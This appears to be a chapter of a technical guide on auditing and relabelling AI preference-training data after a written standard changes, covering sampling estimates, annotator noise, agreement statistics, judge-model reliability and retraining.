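A rule register lists the clauses that changed, but not how many labels those changes affect. A stricter password rule might reverse thousands of preferences in a dataset about shop security and none in a dataset about cooking. Judging every pair again would give the number, but the developer is trying to avoid that expense. An audit of about a thousand pairs is usually enough if it includes pairs that look unrelated to the change and separates the new rule's effect from annotators' ordinary inconsistency.

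### The sampling audit

The audit starts by searching for pairs that a changed clause might affect. If the labels refer to the register, the search begins with pairs whose labels cite the changed clauses. In older data without these references, the search has to use the text itself, looking for words from the old and new clauses, figures such as "seven characters", and resemblance to known examples. Marking too many pairs is better than marking too few, because a needless mark adds only one judgement, while a missed pair keeps its obsolete label.

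Even a broad search misses some pairs. For example, a user might paste in a configuration file with the line `min_len = 7` and ask why the file won't load. Nobody mentions passwords, but one response leaves the 7 alone and the other raises it to 12. The auditors therefore draw one random sample from the marked pairs and another from the unmarked pairs.

Annotators judge both samples under the new edition. They don't see the old labels, and the two samples are mixed together, so they can't guess which pairs should have changed. A label has changed if the other response now wins, or if neither can win because both now fail. The auditors count the change only if the annotator cites a changed clause that explains it and a second annotator, working separately, reaches the same result. Without these conditions, the count would include changes made only because an annotator liked the other response's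 style.

Studies of personal preferences need similar safeguards. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate their preferences before and after planned life events. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences only if two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A one-point threshold would have counted many small fluctuations as changes. Of 470 events, 17.5% met the three-point criterion.

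The estimate itself is simple arithmetic. In this invented example, a search of 100,000 pairs marks 10,000.

| | Marked pairs | Unmarked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Sample | 400 | 600 |
| Changes in the sample | 160 (40%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Estimated changes | 4,000 | 450 |
| Standard error | 245 | 259 |

The estimated total is 4,450 pairs. With $N$ for the size of each group, $n$ for its sample and $p$ for the share that changed, the standard error of the total is

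$$\sqrt{\frac{N_1^2\,p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{N_2^2\,p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{60{,}000 + 67{,}163} \approx 357$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 700 at 95% confidence, so the total probably lies between 3,750 and 5,150. A plain random sample of 1,000 pairs, without the search, would have had a margin of almost 1,300.

The unmarked pairs supply only a tenth of the estimated changes but slightly more than half of the uncertainty (67,163 of 127,163 under the square root), because each changed pair in the unmarked sample stands for 150 pairs in the dataset, compared with 25 in the marked sample. The three changed pairs in the unmarked sample are also too few for the usual formula to work well. An exact calculation puts the true share of changes among unmarked pairs between 0.1% and about 1.5%, or roughly 90 to 1,300 pairs, so the true total could exceed the estimate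 by somewhat more than the margin of 700 suggests.

The unmarked sample is needed even though annotators will find almost nothing in it, because an audit of the marked pairs alone can't put an upper limit on the number of unmarked pairs that changed. Even if annotators had found no changes in 600 unmarked pairs, up to about 0.5% of all unmarked pairs, or 450, could still have changed.

### Why some pairs need judging again under the old edition

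People who judge the same pair twice sometimes contradict themselves, even under the same rules. If the auditors compare old labels only with judgements under the new edition, these contradictions look like drift. The auditors therefore need a control group, another random sample that the same annotators judge during the same weeks under the old edition. The new rule cannot have caused any reversals in this group.

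Noise can greatly inflate the estimate for the unmarked pairs. If annotators reverse 10% of labels for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the auditors count every reversal, the sample of 600 would contain about 60 false changes alongside the three real ones. Scaling up to 90,000 pairs gives 9,000 false changes, twice the true total for the whole dataset.

A rate of 10% is plausible. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The study had five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the positions of the patients shuffled. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers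 in at least three sessions. On average, these 404 people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

An audit compares one old judgement with one new one, so it may find more contradictions than that range suggests. If everyone departed from their usual choice 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two answers from the same person would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If they departed from it 6% of the time, the answers would disagree 11% of the time.

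Inconsistent people were also harder for a model to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how steady their repeated answers were and by how much a simple model of their choices changed between sessions. They then trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everybody's choices together. In three of four tests, the network's errors on the unsteady participants also grew with the number of questions since training. This is consistent with changing preferences, but it doesn't show that fresher labels would fix the problem, because a person who chooses almost at random is hard to predict however recent the labels are.

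The kidney study involved laypeople without a written rule, so its rates don't carry over to a clause about passwords, but its main conclusion does. The paper argues that choices alone can't show whether someone changed their mind for a good reason or was just tired, and it recommends collecting reasons as well. In an audit, the cited clause serves as the reason.

Preferences between chatbot answers can be even less steady. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 58.6% when they had first called a response only "slightly better". The test was small, and some mismatches may not have been full reversals because the scale also offered "about the same". Still, the result suggests that auditors should look first at how strong the original preference was,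 if that was recorded.

Noise can lean in one direction, and it then matters more because it doesn't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which the same people had scored similar items on a 100-point scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.) They counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. One annotator had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

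The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the inconsistency. The 673 cases came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

The direction of the inconsistency is more worrying for an audit. PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than less consistent annotators did. The abstract describes this as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two groups. When Ghafouri and colleagues did remove the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

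No rule had changed in that experiment. A developer who relabels data with a more careful team than the original one could see a shift of this size and wrongly attribute it to the new edition. The control group guards against this only if the same annotators judge both it and the new-edition samples. Recruiting consistent annotators isn't easy, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model.

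The auditors can use the control group to correct their estimate. If $m$ is the share of labels that changed under the new edition and $e$ is the share that changed in the control group, the share that the rule itself changed is approximately

$$d = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

The denominator corrects for noise that hides a real change by switching back a label that the rule change had reversed. The formula assumes that each pair has two possible outcomes and that noise is equally common on changed and unchanged pairs. The same conditions for counting a reversal must apply to both groups, so a reversal in the control group counts only if an annotator cites the old version of a changed clause and a second annotator agrees.

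Suppose 12 of 400 marked control pairs meet these conditions, a rate of 3%. The corrected share is (0.40 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.06), or 39.4%, and the estimate for the marked pairs falls from 4,000 to about 3,940. The correction is small because the strict conditions have already removed most of the noise. It could matter far more for the unmarked pairs, where one reversal among 600 control pairs would account for about a third of the estimated 450 changes.

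A high control rate needs to be investigated as well as subtracted. If the reversals go in both directions and are scattered over many topics, they are probably noise. If most go the same way on one clause, today's annotators may interpret the old rule differently from earlier annotators, or the old labels may have been wrong from the start. Those labels need to be fixed even though the new edition didn't cause the problem.

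### Agreement beyond chance

The second annotator is a useful check only if the two agree more often than they would by chance. When changes are rare, the percentage of agreement doesn't show whether they do. Suppose that in the 600 unmarked pairs, both annotators find a change in 3, only the first does in 4, only the second does in 3, and neither does in 590. They agree on 593 pairs, or 98.8%, but they would also have agreed on 593 if the second annotator had answered "no change" every time without reading the pairs.

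Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if each annotator had handed out the same number of "change" verdicts at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The first annotator found changes in 7 of the 600 pairs and the second in 6. By chance, both would say "change" with probability 7/600 × 6/600, and both would say "no change" with probability 593/600 × 594/600. These add up to 0.97857. Kappa is therefore (0.98833 − 0.97857) / (1 − 0.97857), or about 0.46. Kappa is exactly 0 for the annotator who always answers "no change", because that annotator's agreement is no better than chance.

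A kappa of 0.46 indicates that the count of three depends heavily on how the auditors treat disputed pairs. If they counted all seven disputed pairs as changes, the estimate for the unmarked part of the dataset would rise from 450 to 1,500. The auditors should report both estimates and have someone who knows the standard review the seven pairs.

Many such disputes are about the rule rather than carelessness. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs in the Anthropic dataset that annotators often disagreed on, and attributed only 2% to plain labelling mistakes. In 37%, people applied the same criterion with different thresholds, and in 29% they used different criteria. The rest involved mostly subjective questions. A disputed pair in an audit may therefore point to a word in the new clause that needs an official interpretation before anyone relabels thousands of pairs.

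Annotators who are consistent with themselves may still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and gave very stable ratings when the same pair came back later, but agreement between annotators was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning and 0.606 for similarity of form. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle ordered scales and annotators who each see only some of the items. A plausible explanation for this kind of result, from Ghafouri and colleagues, is that one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive. Repeating questions to the same person would not reveal this difference.

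### Labelling a sample under both editions

The same pairs can serve as both the control group and the new-edition sample. Annotators then judge each pair once under each edition, which statisticians call double coding. It is best to give the two judgements to different people, or to separate them by several weeks and vary the order, because a fresh memory of the first verdict will influence the second. The resulting table shows how many verdicts changed from "meets" to "fails", how many changed the other way and how many stayed the same.

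Official statistics offices have long used this method when they revise a classification. In 1999 the United States began to classify deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases instead of the ninth. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measured the effect by comparing the causes assigned under both revisions to 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths from 1996. For each cause, it divided the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old one.

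Some of these comparability ratios were far from 1. *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, lists a final ratio of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease. For the same set of deaths, the new revision attributed about 30% fewer to influenza and pneumonia. Anderson and colleagues explain that pneumonia often follows another illness, and that the new rules let coders treat it as a consequence of many more conditions and record the other condition as the underlying cause.

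The ratio lets a statistician compare years before and after the revision. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives the example of septicemia, which has a ratio of 1.19. The state had about 318 deaths from it in 1998 under the old rules, equivalent to 379 under the new ones, with a range of 375.3 to 382.7. The actual count for 1999 was 376, so the apparent rise of 18% came almost entirely from the change in classification.

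A developer can convert compliance figures in the same way. Suppose annotators judge 500 answers about passwords under both editions, and 400 meet the old seven-character minimum but only 240 meet the new 12-character one. The ratio of new to old compliance is 0.6, so answers that scored 80% under the old edition would score about 48% under the new one. If monitoring reports show compliance falling from 80% to 50% after the change, the assistant has probably not become worse.

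A ratio can't be used to correct individual labels, though, and it can hide changes. If 40 verdicts move from "meets" to "fails" and 40 move the other way, the ratio is exactly 1 even though 80 labels are wrong. Anderson and colleagues warn that the same can happen with causes of death that have a ratio of 1.00. CDC adds that a national ratio may not suit a particular age group or sex, because the mix of causes can differ. Similarly, a ratio from questions about office logins shouldn't be used for questions about tills.

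Statistics offices face this limit too when they convert old figures to a new classification. They can reclassify every unit or convert only the totals, using a matrix of ratios. *On the error of backcast estimates using conversion matrices* (Arbués and López, 2011) examines the error of the matrix method. Converted totals may be good enough for charts and reports, but training uses each preference pair separately, so it needs the individual judgements.

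The American study also shows how difficult cases can drop out of a sample. Coding software rejected about a fifth of the death certificates, and Anderson and colleagues had time to code only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejects by hand. They thought this was unlikely to seriously bias most ratios, but they left out the ratios for some rare and complicated causes. In a preference audit, the equivalents are pairs that annotators mark "cannot tell". Auditors should count these pairs separately rather than discard them, because their labels may depend on the exact wording of the new clause.

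After the audit, the double-coded pairs are worth keeping as a fixed panel. Yeh and colleagues suggest collecting preferences on the same set of prompts at regular intervals, as search engine researchers do with their test collections. If annotators judge the panel at every revision of the rules, a developer can compare the effects of successive revisions on the same sample.

### Deciding how much to relabel

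The overall rate of change is a poor guide by itself. A dataset of 100,000 pairs might contain 300 about password length, and a new edition might reverse 270 of them. That is 0.27% of the dataset but 90% of the labels from which the model learns about password length. The decision therefore also depends on the share of labels that changed under each changed clause and on how the changes are split between marked and unmarked pairs.

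Concentration also determines how many judgements each correction takes. In the earlier example, relabelling the 10,000 marked pairs would correct about 4,000 labels, at 2.5 judgements per correction. Relabelling the 90,000 unmarked pairs would take 200 judgements per correction, and could even make the data worse. If a cheaper labeller, such as a judge model, is wrong half a percentage point more often than the original annotators, its extra mistakes would cancel out all 450 corrections.

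The thresholds in the following rule are reasonable starting points, but they haven't been tested. The rule uses the upper limit, meaning the top of the 95% range, because a small sample can easily produce a low estimate by chance.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| Upper limit below 1% of the whole dataset and below 5% of the pairs on each changed clause | Leave the labels alone and file the audit |
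| Higher than that, but the upper limit among unmarked pairs is below 2% | Relabel the marked pairs |
| Upper limit among unmarked pairs is 2% or more, and the missed pairs have something in common | Widen the search and audit again |
| Upper limit among unmarked pairs is 2% or more, with no pattern that a search could use | Relabel everything |

The example falls in the second row because the upper limit among its unmarked pairs is about 1.5%. Before relabelling, the auditors should still read the three changed pairs that the search missed. If all three involve configuration files, adding those files to the search takes little work. The auditors then need a fresh sample of the pairs that remain unmarked, because finding the three pairs the search was adjusted to catch doesn't show whether it still misses others.

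The first row requires more evidence than it may seem to, because annotators must judge about 75 of a clause's pairs and find no changes to put its upper limit below 5%. If a clause has only 60 pairs in the dataset, judging all of them is simpler. The same applies to any mandatory requirement with few pairs, because an annotator can judge them all in an afternoon and nobody then has to defend an estimate to an assessor.

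## Relabelling existing pairs under the new rule

An audit identifies the pairs worth relabelling, but not their new labels. Swapping the winner and loser wherever the winner breaks the new rule is the quickest method, but it is often wrong because the old loser may break the rule too. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this mistake the "False Dichotomy Problem". Their method, TRACE, avoids it by judging the two responses separately.

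### Four outcomes for an old pair

TRACE uses a language model to judge whether each response complies with the new rules. If the originally preferred response fails and the rejected one complies, TRACE inverts the preference. If both fail, it suppresses both, making the model being trained less likely to give either response. If the originally preferred response still complies, TRACE retains the pair.

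The four pairs below concern office logins on a payment system that accepts long passwords. The original annotators applied the seven-character minimum. If both responses met it, they preferred the less burdensome one. The new minimum is 12 characters.

| Old winner | Old loser | Verdicts under the new rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 12 characters | Fails, meets | Invert |
| 8 characters | 10 characters | Fails, fails | Suppress both |
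| 12 characters | 6 characters | Meets, fails | Retain |
| 12 characters | 16 characters | Meets, meets | No signal about the rule |

Swapping the label of the second pair would teach the model to recommend 10 characters, which still breaks the new rule. Pairs in which both responses fail are common when a rule becomes stricter. In one test policy, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended a ban on specific medical advice to cover any discussion of alternative medicine. A preferred response that sent the user to a doctor but also described a herbal remedy would now fail, and a rejected response that prescribed a drug would still fail.

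Both responses in the fourth pair comply, so a model can't learn anything about the new minimum from it. Sen Sharma and colleagues group such pairs with the retained ones, which is harmless here because the 12-character response won on the burden guideline, and that guideline hasn't changed.

TRACE can go wrong when a rule is relaxed. PCI DSS used to require a lockout after at most six failed logins and now allows ten. Suppose one response recommends six and the other ten. Six won under the old edition because ten broke the rule. Both now comply, and the burden guideline favours ten, but TRACE would retain the pair because the old winner still complies. TRACE uses retained pairs to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, so it would help preserve an obsolete preference. When both responses comply, the relabeller therefore has to find out why the old winner won. If the recorded reason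 was the changed clause, the old label no longer holds, and the relabeller must judge the pair again under the remaining guidelines.

Judging each response separately also saves work, because a ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, which can be sorted with only nine verdicts. TRACE's yes-or-no verdict is too coarse for ambiguous prompts, so "cannot tell" should remain an option.

### Experts, annotators and judge models

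Experts are the safest relabellers when a clause is new and nobody has settled how to interpret it, but they are slow and expensive. Ordinary annotators cost less, but they need revised guidelines and have to stop applying the old ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues list ambiguous guidelines and lower consistency at scale among the difficulties of this approach.

How often annotators agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. For *PROBE* (2026), which trains AI agents to audit whether other agents comply with policies, two people checked 208 cases, each against the text of one policy, and disagreed on only one. Both were co-authors of the paper, so outsiders might well have disagreed more often. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators judging whether an agent had complied with policy in a whole episode agreed in only 65–74% of cases. Their labels converged only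 after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes. A relabelling project should therefore ask about one clause at a time, whoever does the labelling.

A judge model is much faster than either group, and the developer can give it the new text immediately. The idea goes back to constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the language model uses the developer's principles to criticise and revise responses and to choose the better of two. The model draws one principle for each decision, so it applies every principle many times during training but doesn't check every response against all of them.

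Selecting principles at random may be adequate when they are broad, such as avoiding cruelty, but not for a standard in which every applicable clause is mandatory. A response could be preferred under one clause while breaking another that the model never drew. Relabelling under such a standard requires judging the responses against each relevant clause.

Judge models also improve, and a developer may want to repeat the relabelling with a better one. *BMMS* (2026), a system for measuring compliance with policies supplied at run time, stores the exact judge prompt and the response for every test. A second judge can score the same responses, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. The label table already records a judge's instructions, so it allows the same check.

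### How well judge models apply written rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judge models' verdicts follow the meaning of a policy or only its wording. They gave the models a written safety policy and records of AI agents at work, and asked whether the agents' behaviour was safe. The main tests used four small, cheap models, and a further test used the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

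When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed their verdicts in 32% to 71% of cases, depending on the judge. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", the expected direction. This is good evidence that the judges used the policy text, but it doesn't establish that each new verdict was correct.

Some judges also changed their verdicts when Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent. To measure chance variation, the researchers ran identical prompts three times, and 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front changed a further 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts for three of the small judges. For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, restructuring the sentences changed 10.4%. Rewording had no effect beyond chance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its verdicts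 changed 6.3% of the time on identical prompts. About half of the cases from the main benchmark were ambiguous by design, so rates on simple password questions are probably lower.

A new edition of a standard often rewords clauses without changing what they require. If a developer gives a judge the whole new edition and accepts every changed verdict, some labels will change for no reason. It is safer to rejudge only under clauses that the register marks as changed in substance, and to run the judge under the old text too. A label should change only if the judge reproduces the old verdict under the old clause and gives a different one under the new clause. Two judges from different developers would probably catch more accidental changes, because any two models overlapped by less than 20% in the cases where they changed their verdicts.

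Weng and colleagues also added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the policy, which changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". A row of the rule register contains the same kind of information, so the prompt should include the clause and its exclusions but leave out the edition number and dates.

Long policies seem to be harder still. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared several automatic evaluators with human labels on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement with people ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that answering "compliant" every time would have scored. When the strongest judge also received the policy document, its agreement fell to 0.460. The paper recommends turning each clause into a separate check on individual events and setting aside the parts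 that require interpretation. It hasn't shown that this works, but it fits well with a register of clauses.

Sometimes the written rules don't contain enough information to determine the label. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of models that build AI agents, includes a method for checking this. A model first lists the rules in the policy, each with a quotation that the researchers check against the source. A judge then receives the rules, the facts of a case and its label, and decides whether the label follows from the rules, contradicts them or concerns something they don't cover. The judge also names the rules needed to reach the label. If the label no longer follows when those rules are removed, but still follows when the same number of random rules are removed, the label depends on the policy.

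Only 28 of 50 labels in the compliance task followed from the policy. The labels came from an older dataset with broader definitions than the policy text, so even someone who applied the policy perfectly would have missed some. A label can also fail this test because the label or the judge is wrong, but testing 50 expert labels under the new edition takes little work and can reveal missing definitions before a judge relabels thousands of pairs.

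### Why a good judge can make the data worse

A judge that is accurate on most pairs can still introduce more errors than it fixes if few labels need to change. In the earlier audit example, the new rule changed about 4,450 of 100,000 pairs. Suppose a judge detects 90% of the changed pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged ones. It corrects 4,005 labels but mislabels about 4,780 of the 95,550 pairs that were right. Including the 445 changed pairs it misses, the dataset now has about 5,220 wrong labels, up from about 4,450 before relabelling.

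If the judge sees only the 10,000 pairs that the search marked, 4,000 of which need a new label, it corrects 3,600 of those and wrongly changes 300 others. That leaves 1,150 wrong labels: the 400 it missed, the 300 it wrongly changed, and 450 that needed changing but were in pairs the search didn't mark.

Let $p$ be the share of labels that changed, $r$ the share of those that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of unchanged labels that it wrongly flags. Relabelling without review improves the data if the judge corrects more labels than it spoils:

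$$p\,r > (1-p)\,f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{f}{r+f}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the threshold is 5.3%. Across the whole dataset, 4.45% of pairs changed, which is below the threshold, but 40% of the marked pairs changed, which is far above it. Among the unmarked pairs, 0.5% changed, so a judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.45% of them to be useful there. The audit's sample of 600 unmarked pairs is too small to establish that a judge's error rate is that low.

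The judge in *PROBE* flagged too many cases. It reported violations in 159 of the 207 cases on which the two human annotators agreed. On one policy that the researchers rated critical, every report was wrong, and on another only 18% were right. A developer should therefore measure $r$ and $f$ for each changed clause, using the pairs people already judged in the audit. An average over all clauses could easily hide one on which the judge is useless.

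Human review can remove the false flags. The next table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the judge is equally accurate on marked and unmarked pairs.

| Procedure | Wrong labels left | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all labels alone | 4,450 | 0 |
| Judge relabels all pairs | about 5,220 | 0 |
| Judge relabels marked pairs | 1,150 | 0 |
| Judge checks marked pairs, people review its flags | 850 | 3,900 |
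| Judge checks all pairs, people review its flags | 445 | about 8,780 |
| People judge all marked pairs | 450 | 10,000 |

Reviewing the flags among the marked pairs takes 3,900 judgements and removes 300 errors, or 13 judgements per error. Extending the judge and the review to the unmarked pairs takes about 4,880 more judgements and removes another 405 errors, or 12 per error. A developer who finds the first review worth the money should therefore probably pay for the second too. It also beats having people judge every marked pair, which costs more and leaves about as many errors.

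Real reviewers make mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of the judge's flags that are right, $e$ the reviewers' error rate on flagged pairs, $c$ the cost of one review and $L$ the cost of leaving one wrong label in the data. Review pays when

$$(1 - q - e)\,L > c$$

Among the marked pairs, $q$ is 3,600/3,900, or 92.3%. With perfect reviewers, review is worthwhile if a wrong label costs more than 13 reviews. If reviewers err on 2% of marked pairs, that threshold rises to about 18 reviews. If they err on more than 7.7%, they add more errors than they remove, so review isn't worthwhile even if it is free. Reviewers may be more likely to stay below that limit if they answer a narrow question about one clause than if they simply pick the better response.

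The value of $L$ depends on what the pair teaches. One wrong label among thousands about tone hardly matters, but if only 40 pairs teach the model to include a mandatory clause, each wrong label has much more influence and human review is easy to justify.

### Pairs that the rules do not decide

The arithmetic assumes that every pair has a correct label, but written principles sometimes favour different responses or favour neither. Buyl and colleagues call these cases conflict and indifference, and they call the freedom this leaves to the annotator "alignment discretion". In their third category, consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.

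One study applied 21 general principles to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's human-preference data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which response in a pair followed it better, or answered "neither". Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When they agreed, the human label went against them in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the rate depended on whether annotators had judged general preference, helpfulness or safety.

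Buyl and colleagues describe these contradictions as arbitrary, but the annotators had never received the 21 principles. The figures show how much the labels differ from GPT-4o's reading of a list chosen afterwards, and some of the difference is probably GPT-4o's error. They are still a useful warning that when a developer relabels old data under a new set of principles, many changes may reflect rules the original annotators never had, rather than revisions to rules they had.

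Replacing human labellers with a model judge can also change which principles take priority over others. In the Anthropic data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked about 35% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labels, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ. The text of the principles doesn't include their priority, so reading it would not reveal the shift.

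Certification removes some of this discretion. If response A breaks one mandatory clause and response B breaks another, Buyl and colleagues would count this as a conflict, but an assessor would fail both. Discretion remains when both responses comply. One might give only the 12-character minimum, while the other adds the exception for older systems. If the developer's guidelines include both brevity and completeness, they don't determine which response to prefer.

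Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, builds on these findings with an argument from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. If the principles conflict or favor neither response, they don't determine the label, so it must come from something else, such as an annotator's instructions or a tie-breaking rule. If the dataset contains only the winner, a later reader can't recover how the label was decided. Razeghi recommends logging the reason whenever one principle overrides another, as a judge does in a written opinion.

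For relabelling, this means that the label table needs a status as well as a winner.

| Status | Meaning | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | The rules favour one response | Include |
| Conflict | Rules favour different responses, with no stated priority | Leave out until someone sets a priority |
| Silent | No rule favours either response | Leave out, or keep as a record of taste |
| Cannot tell | The prompt lacks a fact that the rule depends on | Leave out, or write a better response |

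When two rules conflict over a pair, its row should name both. If the developer later decides that completeness outranks brevity, they can record that decision as a dated entry in the rule register and search for every pair the conflict left unresolved. If these pairs had been given a forced label, they would be hard to find among the ordinary ones.

*Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a system that helps people apply organisational policies, treats "needs review" as a correct answer. It is the reference decision in 272 of the 600 test cases, including all 150 that concern conflicting policies. One expert labelled the cases under short, mostly invented policies, so the share is weak evidence about real data. But a test like this can detect a judge that always picks a side, even when the rules don't settle the case, which a test with only two permitted answers cannot do.

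### When somebody must write a new response

Relabelling can only choose between existing answers. If both break the new rule, training the model against them teaches it what to avoid but doesn't show it an acceptable answer. A developer can usually drop the pair if many others teach the same clause correctly. If few or none of the remaining pairs contain a compliant answer, someone has to write one. This is likely after a standard starts requiring answers to mention something new. An ambiguous prompt may also need a new response. If the shop owner doesn't say which login they mean, the best response may be to ask, and neither existing response does.

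TRACE has an optional step for pairs in which both responses fail. A person or a language model writes a compliant answer. This answer becomes the winner in a new pair, and the old winner becomes the loser. Sen Sharma and colleagues consider human corrections the gold standard but costly. A model is cheaper, but it may introduce its own stylistic quirks or values. Their experiments used a model, and no human checked the corrections, so the results don't show how often the new answers complied.

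Writing a new response takes much longer than judging a pair. Suppose each judgement takes two minutes, and writing and checking a response takes 20. If 1,000 of the 10,000 marked pairs need a new response, the writing takes about 333 hours, as long as judging all 10,000 pairs. It takes less time if several of these pairs share a prompt, because one good response can serve as the winner in all of them.

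When only a number in a rule changes, a small edit may be enough. If the minimum rises from eight characters to 12, an editor can change "eight" to "12" in the old winner and keep the rest of the text. The edited answer and the original then differ only in the point that the clause regulates, so the label can't reflect a difference in style. The editor still has to read the whole answer, since a later sentence might explain why eight characters are sufficient. The edited answer also needs its own verdict under every clause that applies.

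### Data cleaning and outdated labels

Automatic methods for finding bad labels in preference data may not be able to replace relabelling after a rule changes. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 of these methods on four datasets. It defines the task as removing or correcting unreliable data, such as a label that favours the worse response. The definition doesn't mention a rule or an edition, so it doesn't account for a label that was right when it was made but became wrong later.

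One method trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the pairs in which the winner outscores the loser by the least, or scores lower. After a rule change, this method can lead to current labels being removed or reversed. If 900 of 1,000 password pairs were labelled under the old edition and 100 under the new one, the reward models mostly learn the old rule, so the 100 current labels look like mistakes.

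Other methods use outside models. In one, six public reward models vote on each label, and in another, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores both responses. Neither method gives the models the text of a rule, so it detects an outdated label only if the models already happen to give a higher score to the response that fits the new rule. Adding the clause to GPT-4o's prompt would help, but GPT-4o would then be a judge model of the kind discussed above, and the same error calculations would apply. The remaining methods filter pairs by properties such as prompt complexity, which are unrelated to the date of a rule.

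In Yeh and Li's comparison, removing a suspect pair usually gave better results than flipping its label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a model trained on the original data averaged 6.3 when scored by a separate reward model. Removing the pairs that most of the six voters disputed raised the score to 8.5, while flipping them lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li explain that some of the flagged labels were correct, and that flipping can't help when both responses are harmful, as in the false dichotomy described earlier.

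A developer needn't delete every pair affected by a new edition. If separate verdicts show that the old loser complies with the new rule and the old winner doesn't, inverting the pair preserves direct evidence of that rule. Removal is the better default if nobody has judged the responses separately. Yeh and Li also had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't measure how many bad labels each method missed or how many good ones it flagged. Their results therefore can't supply the values of $r$ and $f$ needed to decide whether to relabel.

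Cleaning is still useful for ordinary mistakes if the developer runs it on each edition's labels separately. Labels from one edition then can't be outnumbered by conflicting labels from another, so a flagged pair is more likely to contain a real error.

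## Updating a trained model from the revised data

Correcting the labels doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old ones, so the developer still has to retrain it in some form. Repeating the preference training on the whole corrected dataset costs the most. Continuing from the current model with only the changed pairs takes less computing time, but it can damage abilities unrelated to the rule. The cheapest option is to skip most of the relabelling and give older pairs less weight. This reduces the human labelling but not the computing time, since the model still trains on every pair.

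### Training again on the whole corrected set

To repeat the preference training, the developer exports the current pairs from the label table and runs DPO as before on the copy of the model saved just before that stage. This copy was not trained on the old preferences, so the developer doesn't need to undo them.

Updating a trained model from revised data often costs less than a developer might expect, because the judgements are already paid for. The code Sen Sharma and colleagues published for TRACE is set up for three workstation graphics cards, which is modest equipment for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Updating a large commercial model would cost more, because the developer would also have to repeat every later stage of training and the tests that follow.

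The method also requires the earlier copy of the model and the complete dataset, and a company that adapted someone else's finished model may have neither. Even if the company has both, the retrained model will differ from the old one on questions unrelated to the rule, because details such as the order of the pairs affect the result.
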